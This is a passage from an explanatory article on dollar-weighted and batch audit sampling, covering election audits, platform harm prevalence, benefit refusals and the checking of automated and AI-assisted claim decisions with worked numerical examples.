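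Stark reduces the counting in a different way, by checking several contests with the same batches. For each batch, the auditor divides the error in each contest by that contest's margin and keeps the largest result. The paper's example has three overlapping contests and 120,000 ballots, and the total possible error is 22.7 times the margin. If 36 draws produce five taints of 0.04 and no other errors, *P* is 0.243, which meets a risk limit of 25%. Officials would count about 11,400 ballots on average, compared with about 28,000 for three separate audits with the same overall protection.

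### How far officials use batch audits

Hall and colleagues ran four pilot audits in California in 2008, each with a risk limit of 25%. They believed these were the first audits to meet the full definition of risk-limiting.

| Contest | Margin | Batches counted | Ballots counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin County, Measure A | 5.1% | 12 of 18 | 4,336 of 6,157 |
| Yolo County, Measure W | 51.4% | 6 of 114 | 2,585 of 36,418 |
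| Marin County, Measure B | 19.1% | 14 of 544 | 3,347 of 121,295 |
| Santa Cruz County supervisor | 9.6% | 16 of 152 | 7,105 of 26,655 |

The audit of Marin's Measure B checked fewer ballots than the audit of its Measure A, although about 20 times as many people voted on Measure B. The first two pilots didn't sample by possible error, but gave each batch within a group an equal chance of being drawn. For Santa Cruz, Luke Miratrix and Philip Stark used a bound related to the multinomial bound, which sorts taints into three classes instead of 101. The audit confirmed the result despite some errors, and the bound gave a tighter limit than Stringer's formula.

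Counting ballots for Measure A cost $1,501, or about 35 cents a ballot. That figure excludes the statistician's time, most of which was spent retyping election results because the county's software could not export them in a usable form. Hall and colleagues concluded that the methods were too complex for routine use on a large scale.

Later pilots in California found batch audits generally less efficient than ballot polling, according to Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues (2018) in *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program*. They also warn that many Colorado counties might have to change how they handle ballots before they could use batch audits, because their machines report votes only by precinct and the counties do not sort ballots by precinct.

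Batch audits have nevertheless become practical statewide. Georgia counted 706 batches after its 2026 primary to check two contests at a 5% risk limit (Georgia Secretary of State, *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count*). After the June runoff, officials in all 159 counties counted another 401 (Georgia Secretary of State, *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count*, 2026). Software has removed much of the work that slowed the California pilots. Arlo, a free program, handles both batch audits and audits that sample individual ballots (VotingWorks, *Risk-Limiting Audits with Arlo*).

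The Movement Advancement Project (2026) lists 16 states that conduct risk-limiting audits, but it includes pilots and audits of every type, so fewer than 16 states sample batches.

Georgia emphasizes in its announcements that the hand and machine counts agreed on more than 99% of votes. The risk limit is better evidence about the outcome. The agreement rate is weak evidence without the margin, because switching 0.5% of the votes from one candidate to the other changes the margin by a full percentage point.

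A risk limit, however, is only meaningful if the paper ballots correctly record what voters wanted. Free Speech For People (2025), a campaign group, argues that the audits in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Nevada do not deserve the name. All in-person voters in Georgia mark their choices on a touchscreen device that prints the ballot, and the group says that this printout is not a trustworthy record of the voter's choices. If a device prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, the hand count will agree with the machine. This is a non-sampling risk, so counting more batches does not reduce it.

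### Online content: counting by views

Most posts on a platform have few readers and a handful have millions, so Meta estimates how much harmful material its users see by sampling views rather than posts. A post seen 100,000 times is therefore 1,000 times as likely to enter the sample as one seen 100 times. Reviewers decide whether the post seen in each sampled view broke the rules, and Meta calls the share of sampled views that did "prevalence". YouTube calculates its violative view rate in a similar way for videos.

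The size measure is the number of views. Each view has a taint of 1 if the content broke the rules and 0 if it did not, so the average taint is the prevalence. Suppose 10 of a site's 1,000 posts break the rules, and the site has a million views in all. If each of the 10 has 100 views, prevalence is 0.1%. If one of them instead has 50,000 views, prevalence rises to about 5%, although the share of posts that break the rules is still 1%.

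The published figures are small. For the first quarter of 2025, Meta put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08%, and of violent and graphic content at about 0.09%. When YouTube introduced its measure in 2021, it reported a rate of 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, more than 70% lower than three years earlier.

Measuring rates this low takes large samples. At a prevalence of 0.08%, a random sample of 10,000 views would contain about eight violations, and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.03% to 0.16%. Estimating a rate of 0.075% to within 0.005 percentage points with the same confidence would take about 1.15 million views. Showing only that violations are rare takes far fewer. If 6,000 views contain no violations, the upper limit is 3.00 ÷ 6,000, or 0.05%, calculated as it would be for a sample of dollars with no errors.

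For some kinds of content, Meta reduces the number of reviews it needs by sampling more heavily where violations are likely, then weighting the results to correct for this. Suppose software flags 1% of all views, and those views contain 80% of the violations. With the best split between flagged and unflagged views, about 326,000 reviews would give the same precision as 1.15 million drawn at random. Most of the reviews would still go to unflagged views, because the few violations among them are hard to find.

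Because violations are rare, reviewers' mistakes matter more than they would in a ledger with many errors. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless view in 1,000 as a violation, they will estimate a prevalence of about 0.175% when the true figure is 0.075%. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. The platform also writes the rules that define a violation, so prevalence can fall because it loosened the rules, even if what people see hasn't changed.

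The most serious weakness is that every view has equal weight. A view of a crude insult counts as much as a view of a post giving the home address of someone in hiding, even though the viewer of that post may be the person the victim is hiding from. If 20 people see the address on a site with a billion views, a sample of a million views has a 2% chance of including the post. Even if it does, the post adds only one violation in a million to the estimate.

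A platform could give more weight to views of content that might cause severe harm, much as election officials allow for the largest possible error. It would need to estimate the possible harm before reviewing a post, perhaps from the post's subject or users' reports. Someone would also have to decide how many insults equal one exposed address, and no sampling method can settle that. Publishing separate rates for different kinds of harm avoids this weighting problem, but very rare harms would still seldom appear in the sample. Searching for those harms directly and investigating every report are more useful than a prevalence figure.

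View sampling also misses posts that the platform removed by mistake, since nobody can view them. A platform could lower its prevalence figure by deleting anything doubtful, and the figure would not include the harm to people whose posts it deleted. Counting successful appeals gives some idea of that harm, but many people never appeal. Reviewing a random sample of removals would give better evidence.

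### Benefit claims: sampling the refusals

Wrongful refusals of benefits pose the same problem, with more at stake for the people affected. A sample of payments can find people who received too much or too little, but it can't find people who were wrongly refused, because they received no payment. This is true whether the sample is drawn by dollars paid or gives every payment an equal chance.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the audit. *A representative sampling plan for auditing health insurance claims* (Cohen and Naus, 2007) deliberately excludes zero-dollar claims from the sample. The method is meant for cases such as an employer seeking repayment from the company that runs its health plan. The auditor groups the claims by dollar amount, samples a larger share of the groups with large claims, and checks every extremely large claim separately.

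Because the employer is asking for money back, the sampling plan produces a lower limit on total overpayment instead of an upper one. The auditor estimates the total and subtracts an allowance for sampling risk, so the employer is unlikely to demand more than it is owed. Cohen and Naus also choose the sample sizes so that the average claim in each group's sample is close to the average for the whole group, which makes it harder for either side to argue that the sample was unfair. The design is sensible for recovering overpayments, but it can't show how many patients were wrongly refused.

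The US Department of Labor requires states to check both payments and refusals of unemployment insurance. State investigators draw random samples of payments and rework each case, contacting the worker and past employers where necessary. They also draw separate samples of refusals made for three reasons: the applicant had not earned enough to qualify, had left their last job in a way that disqualified them, or had failed a continuing requirement, such as being available for work.

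The standard sample is 480 payments a year in most states and 150 refusals of each kind. If 15 of 150 refusals are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 15%. A sample of 150 is enough to reveal a serious problem in one state, but not a modest change from one year to the next.

The two samples' error rates also can't be meaningfully added, because the payment sample measures a share of dollars and the refusal sample measures a share of decisions. Suppose a state refuses 40,000 claims and 10% of the refusals are wrong. The 4,000 people wrongly refused might have received $5,000 each, or $20 million in total, but the state can't report such a figure until someone works out what each of them was owed. An agency could estimate the amount at stake in each refusal from the applicant's earnings and use it as the size measure, giving refusals of larger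 claims a greater chance of review.

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food, also uses two samples. Reviewers check one sample of households that received benefits and another of cases in which the state denied, suspended or ended benefits. The payment error rate comes from the first sample alone. For the 2024 fiscal year it was 10.93%, made up of 9.26% in overpayments and 1.67% in underpayments. The Department of Agriculture adds the two, so underpayments to some households don't offset overpayments to others. It ignored errors of $56 a month or less that year.

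The 1.67% covers only households that received something. It includes a family that should have received $400 a month and got $300, but not one that should have received $400 and got nothing. Wrongful refusals go into a separate case and procedural error rate, which has no dollar amounts. That rate also counts procedural faults, such as a late or unclear notice, so a family wrongly refused food assistance can count the same as one correctly refused but sent a confusing letter. A high rate therefore doesn't show how many eligible people went without help. Reporting the wrong decisions separately, with the benefits lost, would make the rate much more informative.

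The choice of measure affects how states behave. A federal law of July 2025, as passed, requires states with a payment error rate of 6% or more to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits starting in fiscal year 2028. Suppose a state has 1,000 doubtful applications for $200 a month each, and 700 of the applicants are eligible. Approving them all produces $60,000 a month in wrong payments. Refusing them all withholds $140,000 a month from eligible households but adds nothing to the payment error rate. A state under financial pressure therefore has reason to demand more paperwork and refuse anyone who can't supply it.

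Even a good sample of refusals leaves out people who gave up before the agency made a decision, or who never applied. They are missing from both lists, so finding them requires another record, as finding an unrecorded debt does in accounting. For example, a state could sample workers from employers' reports of job losses and ask those who made no claim why.

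## Applying the method to automated decisions

An agency that lets software decide claims can use monetary unit sampling to estimate an upper limit on how much wrong decisions cost. Each decision needs a known amount of money at stake, and someone must be able to determine the right decision. The method works well for payment claims but poorly for decisions about liberty or health, because the stakes of those decisions aren't recorded in dollars.

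### Matching the parts

| In a financial audit | For automated decisions |
|---|---|
| Ledger of recorded balances | List of all decisions, including refusals |
| Recorded amount | Stake: the amount that could be lost or wrongly withheld if the decision is wrong |
| Misstatement | Amount actually lost or withheld |
| Taint | Share of the stake lost |
| Tolerable misstatement | Loss limit set in advance |
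| Auditor | Reviewer able to find the right answer |
| Upper misstatement limit | Upper limit on the total loss |

The natural stake for a claim is the amount claimed. Suppose someone claims $1,000, is entitled to $800 and receives $500. The loss is $300 and the taint is 0.30. If the claimant is entitled to nothing and receives the full $1,000, the taint is 1.00. As long as the right payment lies between zero and the amount claimed, the loss can't exceed the stake, whether the claimant is underpaid or overpaid.

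Managers have to set the loss limit before the review, since anyone who sees the results first can choose a limit just above them.

Taints also keep small errors from being overstated. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks that involve spending money, treats a run's whole cost as lost if the run contains a money error, so a duplicate charge of $0.001 can count as the loss of everything the agent spent. With taints, only the $0.001 would count as lost.

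### Checking 200,000 claim decisions

Suppose an agency's software decided 200,000 claims last year, paying each in full or refusing it. The claims totaled $400 million, and the software paid $300 million and refused $100 million. The agency will accept a total loss of up to $4 million, or 1% of the amount claimed, at a 5% risk. Dividing $4 million by the confidence factor of 3.00 gives an interval of $1.33 million, so the agency needs 300 selections.

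Sampling by amount paid would leave out every refused claim, whereas with sampling by amount claimed, about 75 of the 300 selections are refusals. If the software wrongly refused $10 million of valid claims, or 2.5% of the money claimed, 300 random selections would have a 99.95% chance of including at least one of those claims.

If the reviewers find no errors, the upper limit is $4.0 million and the decisions pass. Suppose instead that they find two. One is a refused claim that the software should have paid in full, with a taint of 1.00, and the other is a payment that was 40% too high. The Stringer formula then gives:

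$1.333 million × (3.00 + 1.75 × 1.00 + 1.55 × 0.40) = about $7.16 million

This is 1.8% of the amount claimed and well over the loss limit, although the best estimate of the loss is only $1.87 million. The agency would need to review more decisions or trace the errors to their causes.

The $7.16 million covers overpayments and wrongful refusals together, without letting one offset the other. The agency can also use the same sample to compute separate limits, each at a 5% risk, of $4.93 million for overpayments and $6.33 million for wrongful refusals. The limit for wrongful refusals is 6.3% of all the money refused, so a sample large enough for the whole list may be too small for the refusals. To conclude that wrongful refusals make up no more than 1% of the money refused, the agency would need 300 selections from the refusals alone, with no errors among them.

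### What 300 random decisions would show

An agency that sampled 300 decisions, each with an equal chance of selection, and found no errors would get an upper limit on the error rate of 3.00 ÷ 300, or 1% of decisions. With two errors, the limit would be 2.1%, or 4,200 decisions. The payment that was 40% too high would count as much as the claim refused outright.

These limits do not determine how much the wrong decisions cost. The average claim is $2,000, so 2,000 wrong decisions would cost $4 million if they were on average claims, but $40 million if they were on claims of $20,000. The dollar sample, in turn, leaves the number of wrong decisions uncertain. A limit of $4 million would still allow 40,000 wrong decisions on claims of $100, a fifth of all the software's decisions.

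The two measures can also differ widely in real data. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) tested a rule for deciding when software may approve transactions without a person. Reviewers check a random sample of transactions, and the software may approve those in a given range of fraud scores only if the upper limit on their fraud rate is low enough. The rule counts transactions, but Deng also calculated the share of value that was fraudulent. For European card payments, fraud's share of the approved value was 3.17 times its share of the approved transactions. The ratio was 1.21 for online purchases and 0.043 for Bitcoin transactions. About 1.9% of the approved Bitcoin transactions were fraudulent, but they held less than 0.1% of the value.

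A dollar sample overrepresents large claims, so the share of errors in the sample is not the share of all decisions that are wrong. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) shows how much oversampling can distort a raw error rate. A panel of language models found major errors in 6.9% of 3,000 sampled translations, but the sample deliberately included extra high-risk passages. Weighting each group by its true size brought the estimate down to 2.9%.

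The claims agency could make a similar correction, but the result would be very unstable. At an interval of $1.33 million, a wrong decision on a $50,000 claim stands for about 27 decisions, and one on a $200 claim stands for 6,667. The estimate would depend almost entirely on whether the sample happened to include an error on a small claim. It is simpler to draw a second sample in which every decision has the same chance of being selected.

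### A test on university grants

In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) used dollar sampling to check labels that AI models had assigned to real financial records. The aim was to measure how much private grant money to US universities was for research. Donors' tax filings listed 799,675 grants worth $126.4 billion, each with a short description such as "General support". A rule-based program and three language models labelled the 121,070 distinct descriptions as research, not research or unclear. For grants paid from 2020 to 2024, the four sets of labels gave research totals ranging from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion.

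The stake of a description was the total value of the grants that shared it. The one-word description "Education" appeared on 45,082 grants, so $13.9 billion depended on its label. The same idea suits software that applies one rule to thousands of claims, because a reviewer can check all the money that depends on the rule by checking the rule once.

Koomullil sorted the descriptions into six groups according to how the three language models had classified them. People then read 651 descriptions, mostly chosen within each group in proportion to their dollar amounts, with the largest certain to be included. Koomullil used the human labels to correct eight sets of machine predictions, and the corrected totals all fell between $13.4 billion and $13.8 billion. The human sample alone gave an estimate of $13.45 billion. Adding the best predictions narrowed its 95% interval by only about 3%, because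 the grouping had already used most of the information the models provided.

An office with 120,000 labels also has to decide which ones to accept without a human check. One of Koomullil's rules aimed to keep wrong labels below 5% of the accepted dollars. It accepted 80% of the dollars that nobody had sampled, and in tests on held-out human labels, 0.6% of the accepted dollars had wrong labels. Koomullil does not claim that the rule is guaranteed to work, and gives an example in which it would accept bad labels more often than intended.

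A second rule, with a looser target of 20%, accepted 77% of the dollars when it weighted errors by money but accepted nothing when it counted every description equally. Some descriptions had less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection, so the sample contained far too little evidence about those with small dollar amounts. An agency that wants a limit on the number of wrong decisions has to plan for it before drawing the sample.

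### Knowing the stake before the review

When an automated system decides a claim, the amount claimed is on the form before anyone checks the decision. The stakes of a chatbot's answer to a medical question are much harder to know, because they depend on whether the answer is about a mild headache or a drug overdose, and on what the user does next.

A rough guess at each decision's stake can be good enough for choosing what to review. If every decision has some chance of selection, and reviewers divide each loss by that decision's actual chance, a poor guess makes the estimated total less precise but does not bias it. The upper limit requires more care, because it is not valid if a loss can exceed the guessed stake.

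Asking a language model to guess the stakes adds another source of error. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared how people and language models rated mistakes in picture descriptions. People rated a wrong colour about 20 points less severe than a wrong age, while GPT-4o rated the two about the same. An agency could test a model's guesses against human ratings first, but it would still need a firm maximum for each type of decision.

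### Harm beyond the stake

Suppose the software wrongly refuses a $300 claim for help with rent, and the family loses its home at a cost of $20,000. The taint is 67 instead of 1. A clean sample still puts an upper bound of $4 million on the amount claimed in wrongly decided cases, but if the full $4 million had a taint of 67, the total harm would be $267 million.

The agency can fix this by raising the stake. If it handles 10,000 refusals of this kind and gives each a stake of $20,000, the total stake grows by $197 million, and keeping the same interval takes 148 more selections. The reviews also take longer, because reviewers then have to find out what happened to the family as well as whether the refusal was right.

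Some decisions have no realistic maximum for the damage they could cause. An AI agent with $50 to spend and access to a company's customer database can do far more than $50 of damage, so a sample weighted by spending would be a poor check on it. Restricting the agent's access would be better protection.

### Who sets the stake

Many systems both read the claim and decide it. If the software misreads a $10,000 claim as $100 and pays $100, the claimant loses $9,900, and the claim's chance of selection falls from 0.75% to 0.0075%. Monetary unit sampling has the same problem with understated debts, so the stake should come from a source the software can't change, such as the figure the claimant typed into the form.

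The system's output can still help to organise the sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses a model's stated confidence to sort its answers into groups, then samples at random within each group and weights the results by group size. The estimate stays valid even if the confidence is misleading, because every answer in a group has the same chance of selection. If the confidence scores help to predict which answers are correct, the estimate is also more precise.

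### Adding up different kinds of harm

Suppose the same software also flags people for suspected fraud, and 1,000 of them spend a night in detention. To include these decisions in the total stake, the agency has to put a dollar value on a night in detention. At $500, they add $500,000 to the total, and the sample would probably include none of them. At $50,000, it would include about 38.

Giving each decision a severity score hides the problem without solving it. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ranked AI answers for human review by multiplying the risk that each was wrong by its impact and by how easily a reviewer could repair it, then dividing by the cost of review. They gave a wrong number an impact of 1 and a wrong conclusion an impact of 3. They acknowledge that the result can be read as an expected benefit only if the impact scores are meaningful as quantities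 and losses can be added together. On that reading, one wrong conclusion is exactly as bad as three wrong numbers, and few people would be confident of that.

The choice of severity scale can greatly change a ranking. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) ranks language models by how their errors are spread over a nine-point severity scale. Rankings made with a seven-point scale had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original, and those made with a five-point scale had a correlation of 0.16.

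Assessing each type of harm separately is safer. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) proposes setting the level of human oversight by four risk tiers, based on how much influence the model has and how serious a wrong decision would be. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes designs in which a person approves any decision that exceeds a set value or affects a vulnerable group. The claims agency could have a person review every detention and sample only the decisions about money. If it wants three separate limits with at most a 5% risk that any is wrong, it can allow each a 1.67% risk. This raises the confidence factor from 3.00 to 4.09 and increases each sample size by a little over a third.

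Even a sum of money cannot always be divided among individual decisions. Payments for the biodiversity credits that Lin and colleagues studied depend on a diversity score for the whole set of wildlife records. The labels submitted in Kenya gave a score of 8.16, which fell to 4.94 after experts corrected them. Wrongly labelling an animal as a lion raises the score a lot if there are few other lions and much less if there are many, so the effect of an error depends on the other records. Lin and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the score by using a simpler formula that never gives a lower result and in which each record counts for a fixed amount. For the lower limit, they had to rule out every mix of species that would give a smaller score. Across five scores of this kind, directing checks to the labels that mattered most took 36% to 71% fewer checks than random sampling.

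### Decisions missing from the list

If a chatbot tells someone that they don't qualify and they never apply, the agency's list of 200,000 decisions does not include them. The list may also leave out claims that the software closed because a document was missing. The agency could find the closed claims using a separate log of forms received, but it would have to sample the chatbot's conversations to find the people who never applied.

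Sampling requires a complete list of decisions, which complaints don't provide. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that AI answers often reach a human reviewer because somebody complained or something flagged them, in which case nobody knows each answer's chance of selection. Complaints also miss people who never learn that they were entitled to money.

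Next year's decisions are missing as well. Deng proves that no audit of past decisions can guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how fast it can change. That assumption greatly affects how much an organisation can automate. The software could approve 84.4% of online purchases on its own when Deng assumed no change, but only 5.4% when the fraud rate could rise each day by 2.5% of the permitted maximum, because the evidence was then too old. An agency that updates its software often should draw samples throughout the year.

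### Whether the reviewer is right

Koomullil had three people label the same 651 descriptions under the same written rules. Their labels produced totals of $10.1 billion, $11.3 billion and $14.0 billion. The gap between the highest and lowest was 2.7 times the width of the 95% interval for sampling error, and a larger sample would not have closed it. One of the three relabeled 150 descriptions some weeks later and gave only 75% of them the same label as before.

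The readers had disagreed about whether 152 of the descriptions counted as research. They later discussed these and reached a unanimous decision on each. They settled on "research" for 46 of the 84 descriptions that only one of them had originally called research, and the total came to $13.5 billion, compared with $11.6 billion by majority vote. If the rules for claims are this open to interpretation, the agency should clarify them before it pays for a bigger sample.

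Reviewers who see the software's decision first may simply agree with it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. When they had AI help, 45.5% of their errors came from relying on it too much. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of insuring losses from AI agents, an expert received 300 suggested labels and left 295 unchanged, which could mean that the suggestions were excellent or that the expert deferred to them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends making reviewers decide before they see the system's answer, and checking a sample of the cases where they agreed with it.

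People and models can also make the same mistakes independently. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes recording both answers for every case and gives an example with 1,000 medical cases. Only the model is wrong in 60, only the clinician in 80, and both in 15, so the clinician is wrong in 20% of the 75 cases where the model is wrong. If reviewers of claims missed 20% of the wrong dollars, a clean sample of 300 would support a limit of $5 million instead of $4 million. The agency can allow for this only if it has measured how much its reviewers miss, for instance by having a more experienced colleague recheck some of their cases.

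### Small losses to the same people

A limit on the total loss does not limit what any one person loses. Suppose the software wrongly refuses a $200 monthly supplement to the same 1,000 disabled people all year. The total is $2.4 million, which is within the $4 million loss limit, but each person has lost $2,400.

A sample of 300 by amount claimed has about an 84% chance of including at least one of these refusals, but the reviewer may see only a single $200 mistake. If the agency treats each person as the item and their total claims for the year as the stake, the chance of selection stays the same, but the reviewer sees all twelve refusals together.

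To put an upper limit on the number of people who lose a lot, the agency has to give each person an equal chance of being sampled. If 1,000 of its 50,000 claimants have serious losses, a random sample of 300 has a 99.8% chance of including at least one of them. A sample that included none would put an upper limit of 500 on the number of claimants with serious losses. Estimating error rates for particular groups, such as disabled people, requires a different design with a large enough sample from each group.

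### Sending reviewers to the costliest errors

Whether a decision is worth checking depends on how likely it is to be wrong as well as on the money at stake, and the software is probably right about many of the largest claims. Koomullil tested a method that chooses descriptions in proportion to their dollar value times the uncertainty of their labels. With 100 human labels, including those used to estimate the uncertainty, the typical error in the total was 42% smaller than when sampling by dollars alone.

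The gain depends on accurate estimates of uncertainty. With an overconfident model, the typical error at 100 labels was $2.39 billion, compared with $1.31 billion when Koomullil sampled by dollars. The method almost never chose labels in which the model had high confidence, so when it did choose one and the label was wrong, that label had to represent a huge amount of unexamined money. Giving half the weight to dollars alone reduced the error to $1.41 billion. This mixture is the better choice for an agency that has not tested whether its software's confidence is accurate.

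Park and colleagues aimed to correct as many wrong answers as possible rather than estimate a total. They built a test with 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, made half of the answers deliberately wrong, and allowed review of 20%. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by their fuller score both filled almost the whole review queue with wrong answers, but the fuller score raised the number that a reviewer could definitely correct from about 43 to 102.

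Despite this improvement, the queue left more of the serious errors unreviewed. The share of error left unreviewed, weighted by impact, rose from 55% to 67%, and no answer that overstated the scope of a finding reached a reviewer. Those answers were hard to repair, so they received low scores. The errors were artificial and the researchers chose the scores, so a real queue might behave differently. A ranked queue also gives no upper limit on the remaining harm, because the items at the bottom have no chance of review. An agency that uses a ranked queue still needs to review a random sample of the remaining items.

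Other recent methods do provide limits but count every error equally. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) sends an AI system's less certain decisions to an expert and keeps the share of errors that escape review close to or below a chosen level. It works even if the system's confidence scores are poor, but it assumes that the expert is always right. Because it counts errors equally, it doesn't distinguish between losses of very different sizes. If the system makes 1,000 errors and 5% escape, those 50 errors lose $5,000 on $100 claims and $2.5 million on $50,000 claims. *SemReuse* (Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues, 2027) audits the stored results of searches by a language model. It also counts every document equally, and it treats whatever the model would say if asked again as the right answer.

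### Whether money is a good measure

The main argument for measuring mistakes in money is practical. Organisations already record it, losses of $500 and $300 add up to $800 without debate about weights, and managers can compare the resulting limit with a budget. Counting decisions also involves a value judgment, since it treats a $20 mistake and a $20,000 mistake as equally important.

The main argument against sampling automated decisions by dollar amount is that a dollar matters more to some people than to others. This method gives the least protection to the people with the smallest claims. A $20,000 business claim is 100 times as likely to be reviewed as a $200 claim for food, although the family refused the $200 may be worse off than the business refused the $20,000.

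A minimum stake would reduce this problem and require few extra selections. Suppose 50,000 of the agency's claims are for $200 each. Treating each as a stake of $1,000 makes it five times as likely to be selected. This adds $40 million to the total stake, so the review needs 30 more selections. The loss on one of these claims is still at most $200, so its taint is at most 0.20 and the upper limit remains valid. Choosing $1,000 is a judgment about fairness, which the agency should make openly and before the review.

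Any price put on a wrong decision about detention, medical treatment or the removal of a child would be so arbitrary that the total would mean little. It is better to count the wrong decisions of each kind, reviewing every decision where that is practical and a large sample where it is not. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* points out that if about 1% of cases end in serious harm, reviewers need to examine around 1,000 cases to expect ten examples.
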